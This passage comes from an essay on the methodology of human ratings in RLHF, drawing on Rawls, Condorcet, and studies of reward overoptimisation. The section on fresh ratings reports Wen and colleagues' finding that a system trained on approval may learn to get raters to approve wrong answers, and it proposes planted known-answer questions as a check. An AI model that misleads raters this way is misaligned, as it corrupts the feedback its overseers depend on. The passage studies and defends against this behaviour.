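One reason to expect that result is that models fitted to the same votes learn the same mistakes and so agree on them. More ratings don't correct these mistakes. After the car-sale vote of seven to three, a rough 95% interval for the score gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2. After 700 votes to 300, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.0. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A leads only because of its warmth and B would be ahead by 0.5 on substance. The correct gap is then −0.5, which the interval from ten votes barely includes and the interval from a thousand excludes.

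To avoid overconfidence, the developer has to add doubt about the raters themselves. The ten votes give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.69. If he thinks a shared bias might shift any gap by about one unit either way, he can treat the bias as a second source of error with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the variances gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.69² + 1²) ≈ 1.2. After a thousand votes it is still just over 1, and no number of votes will bring it below 1. He has to estimate the size of the bias from something other than the votes, such as an experiment in which someone rewrites both replies in the same tone.

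A variance-aware model estimates how much raters disagree, so it wouldn't detect a prejudice they all shared. Its estimate of disagreement would be close to zero.

### Fresh ratings

Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimisation to replies unlike any the reward model had learned from, so a developer has to collect new ratings as the system's replies change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives another reason to collect new ratings. It describes ratings as a static snapshot, while users and the world keep changing.

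On the evidential reading, these two reasons call for different responses. Old ratings don't cover new kinds of reply, so the developer needs more ratings. When opinions have changed, the old verdicts may still be better. If raters in 2030 are more relaxed about hidden defects than raters were in 2025, the later votes are additional evidence, and the developer should ask what changed people's minds before discarding the earlier votes. Rawls wanted verdicts that hold at different times, and would have been wary of one that only the latest panel gives. Where the target is current convention, as with slang or forms of address, new ratings should replace old ones.

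New ratings can also be worse evidence than old ones, because a system trained on approval may have learned to get raters to approve wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found. A developer can watch for this by mixing unannounced questions with known answers into every round. If raters start to misjudge more of them, the system is probably misleading them on the other questions too.

Raters also need up-to-date knowledge of the system. Dandekar and colleagues call the ideal belief about a system's abilities a theoretical reference point and don't propose estimating it, but a developer could show raters a fair sample of the current system's successes and failures before each round.

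### Revising verdicts and principles together

So far, the principles have been drawn from the verdicts and have sometimes corrected them. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes that all of training should work in both directions. It uses the philosopher Norman Daniels's distinction between a narrow and a wide form of Rawls's method. The narrow form brings considered judgments and principles into agreement. The wide form adds background theories, from fields such as psychology or economics, whose support must be largely independent of the moral judgments being tested. Judgments, principles and theories can each be revised to fit the others.

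In the car sale, the votes favour A, but a draft principle requires sellers to disclose defects the buyer hasn't noticed. Under the narrow method, we ask whether people would be less willing to give up the judgment for A or the principle. Under the wide method, we can also use psychological findings. If readers rate warm text highly whatever it advises, that counts against the votes without presupposing any view about honesty.

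Brophy thinks alignment work already resembles this process, since developers collect messy judgments, filter them, write principles and test the result. He objects that constitutional AI keeps its principles fixed. The model may reinterpret them, he says, as the US Supreme Court reinterprets the constitution, but its verdicts don't lead anyone to amend them. Companies can rewrite their principles between models, so his objection is too strong as a description of what they do, though the training method doesn't require these revisions.

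An old objection, which Brophy traces to Richard Hare and Brandt, is that reflective equilibrium merely tidies up people's prejudices. Brophy replies that the filtering removes hasty and self-interested judgments, and that background theories give an independent check. This reply is good where scientific evidence bears on the question, as it does with tone and wording, but weaker on how much friends owe each other, which a theory with no moral content will seldom settle.

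Critics also say that people could reach several different equilibria, each coherent. Brophy answers that we can compare them as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the facts. But rival scientific theories usually predict different observations eventually, while two moral systems might differ only in their verdicts, with each system's verdicts correct by its own standards.

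A practical difficulty is that in training, the developer revises the raters' verdicts for them. In Rawls's procedure, the judge who gave the verdict sees the principle and decides whether to withdraw the verdict. To follow Rawls, the developer would have to tell the raters that a rule such as "choose the warmer reply" explains most of their votes, and ask whether they stand by those votes. Clifford and colleagues suggest a partial step, flagging the pairs whose verdict depends on which model applies the list of principles, so that people can look at them again and revise the principles.

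### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not adequately represent human values. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so a person can consistently prefer to cheat his friends. The paper instead proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

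Ratings are still useful on this view. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises it, a rater's choice is a judgment of "goodness-of-a-kind", meaning whether a reply meets the criteria for a good reply of its type in that context. A person can recognise a good kitchen knife without wanting one, and a rater who would hide the defect himself can likewise see that reply B is the better advice from an assistant.

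The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that preferences "are what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If that were true of all ratings, they would not be evidence of anything. But an explanation is clear or unclear to particular readers, and once we specify those readers, we can give it to ten of them and test what they understood.

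The proposal is hard to apply to chatbots because their role is new. Solicitors and doctors have long-standing rules about what they owe to people other than their clients and patients, but what a chatbot owes to its user's friend is much less settled. A rater who has to judge whether B is good "as an assistant" will therefore rely on her own view. Roles can also have bad norms. If every dealer in a town keeps quiet about faults, A may be perfectly good advice by the standards of dealers there.

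Including everyone with a stake guards against this, since the friend would have a say. But full agreement is unlikely on any question that divides people, and someone must decide who has a stake. The stakeholders might also agree on something wrong, as can happen with any fair process, unless their agreement itself makes the standards right. That view would be a definitional reading with the stakeholders as judges.

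### The demands and the evidence for each method

| Demand | Source | Method that serves it | How far researchers have tested the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the ratings are evidence of | Condorcet's theorem, which needs an answer that doesn't depend on the vote | Agreed norms for a role | A philosophical proposal |
| Choose raters by their traits and not their verdicts | Rawls's definition of a competent judge | Screening for care, knowledge and attention to both sides | Little direct evidence; Ziegler and colleagues stressed labels that match researchers' goals |
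| Collect verdicts from people who aren't applying the principles under test | Rawls's conditions on a considered judgment | Separate panels with and without the guideline | Little direct evidence |
| Use familiar cases and judges with no stake | Rawls's conditions on a considered judgment | Raters with relevant experience; settled real disputes | Little direct evidence |
| State the principles behind the verdicts | Rawls's definition of an explication | Inverse constitutional AI and its refinements | Tests on several datasets: lists reproduce about 65% of votes, and the result depends on which model applies them |
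| Let principles and verdicts correct each other | Rawls's test of principles against verdicts, and his later work | Wide reflective equilibrium; editing recovered principles | Brophy offers a philosophical framework; Findeis and colleagues leave the test of edited lists to later work |
| Stay uncertain about situations that nobody rated | Statistics: votes cover only the replies that people compared | Inverse reward design; several reward models with cautious scoring | Encouraging early experiments with hand-written rewards; cautious scoring reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it |
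| Stay uncertain about errors that raters share | Statistics: more votes don't reduce a shared bias | A separate allowance for bias, estimated from outside the votes | Little direct evidence |
| Collect fresh ratings as replies change | Statistics: training moves replies away from the rated ones | Repeated rounds, with questions whose answers the developer knows | Gao and colleagues calculated the gain under simplifying assumptions; Wen and colleagues showed that later ratings can be less accurate |
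| Tell raters what the system can do | Rawls's requirement that judges know the facts | Showing raters the system's successes and failures | One small study with driving videos by Dandekar and colleagues, and simulations |
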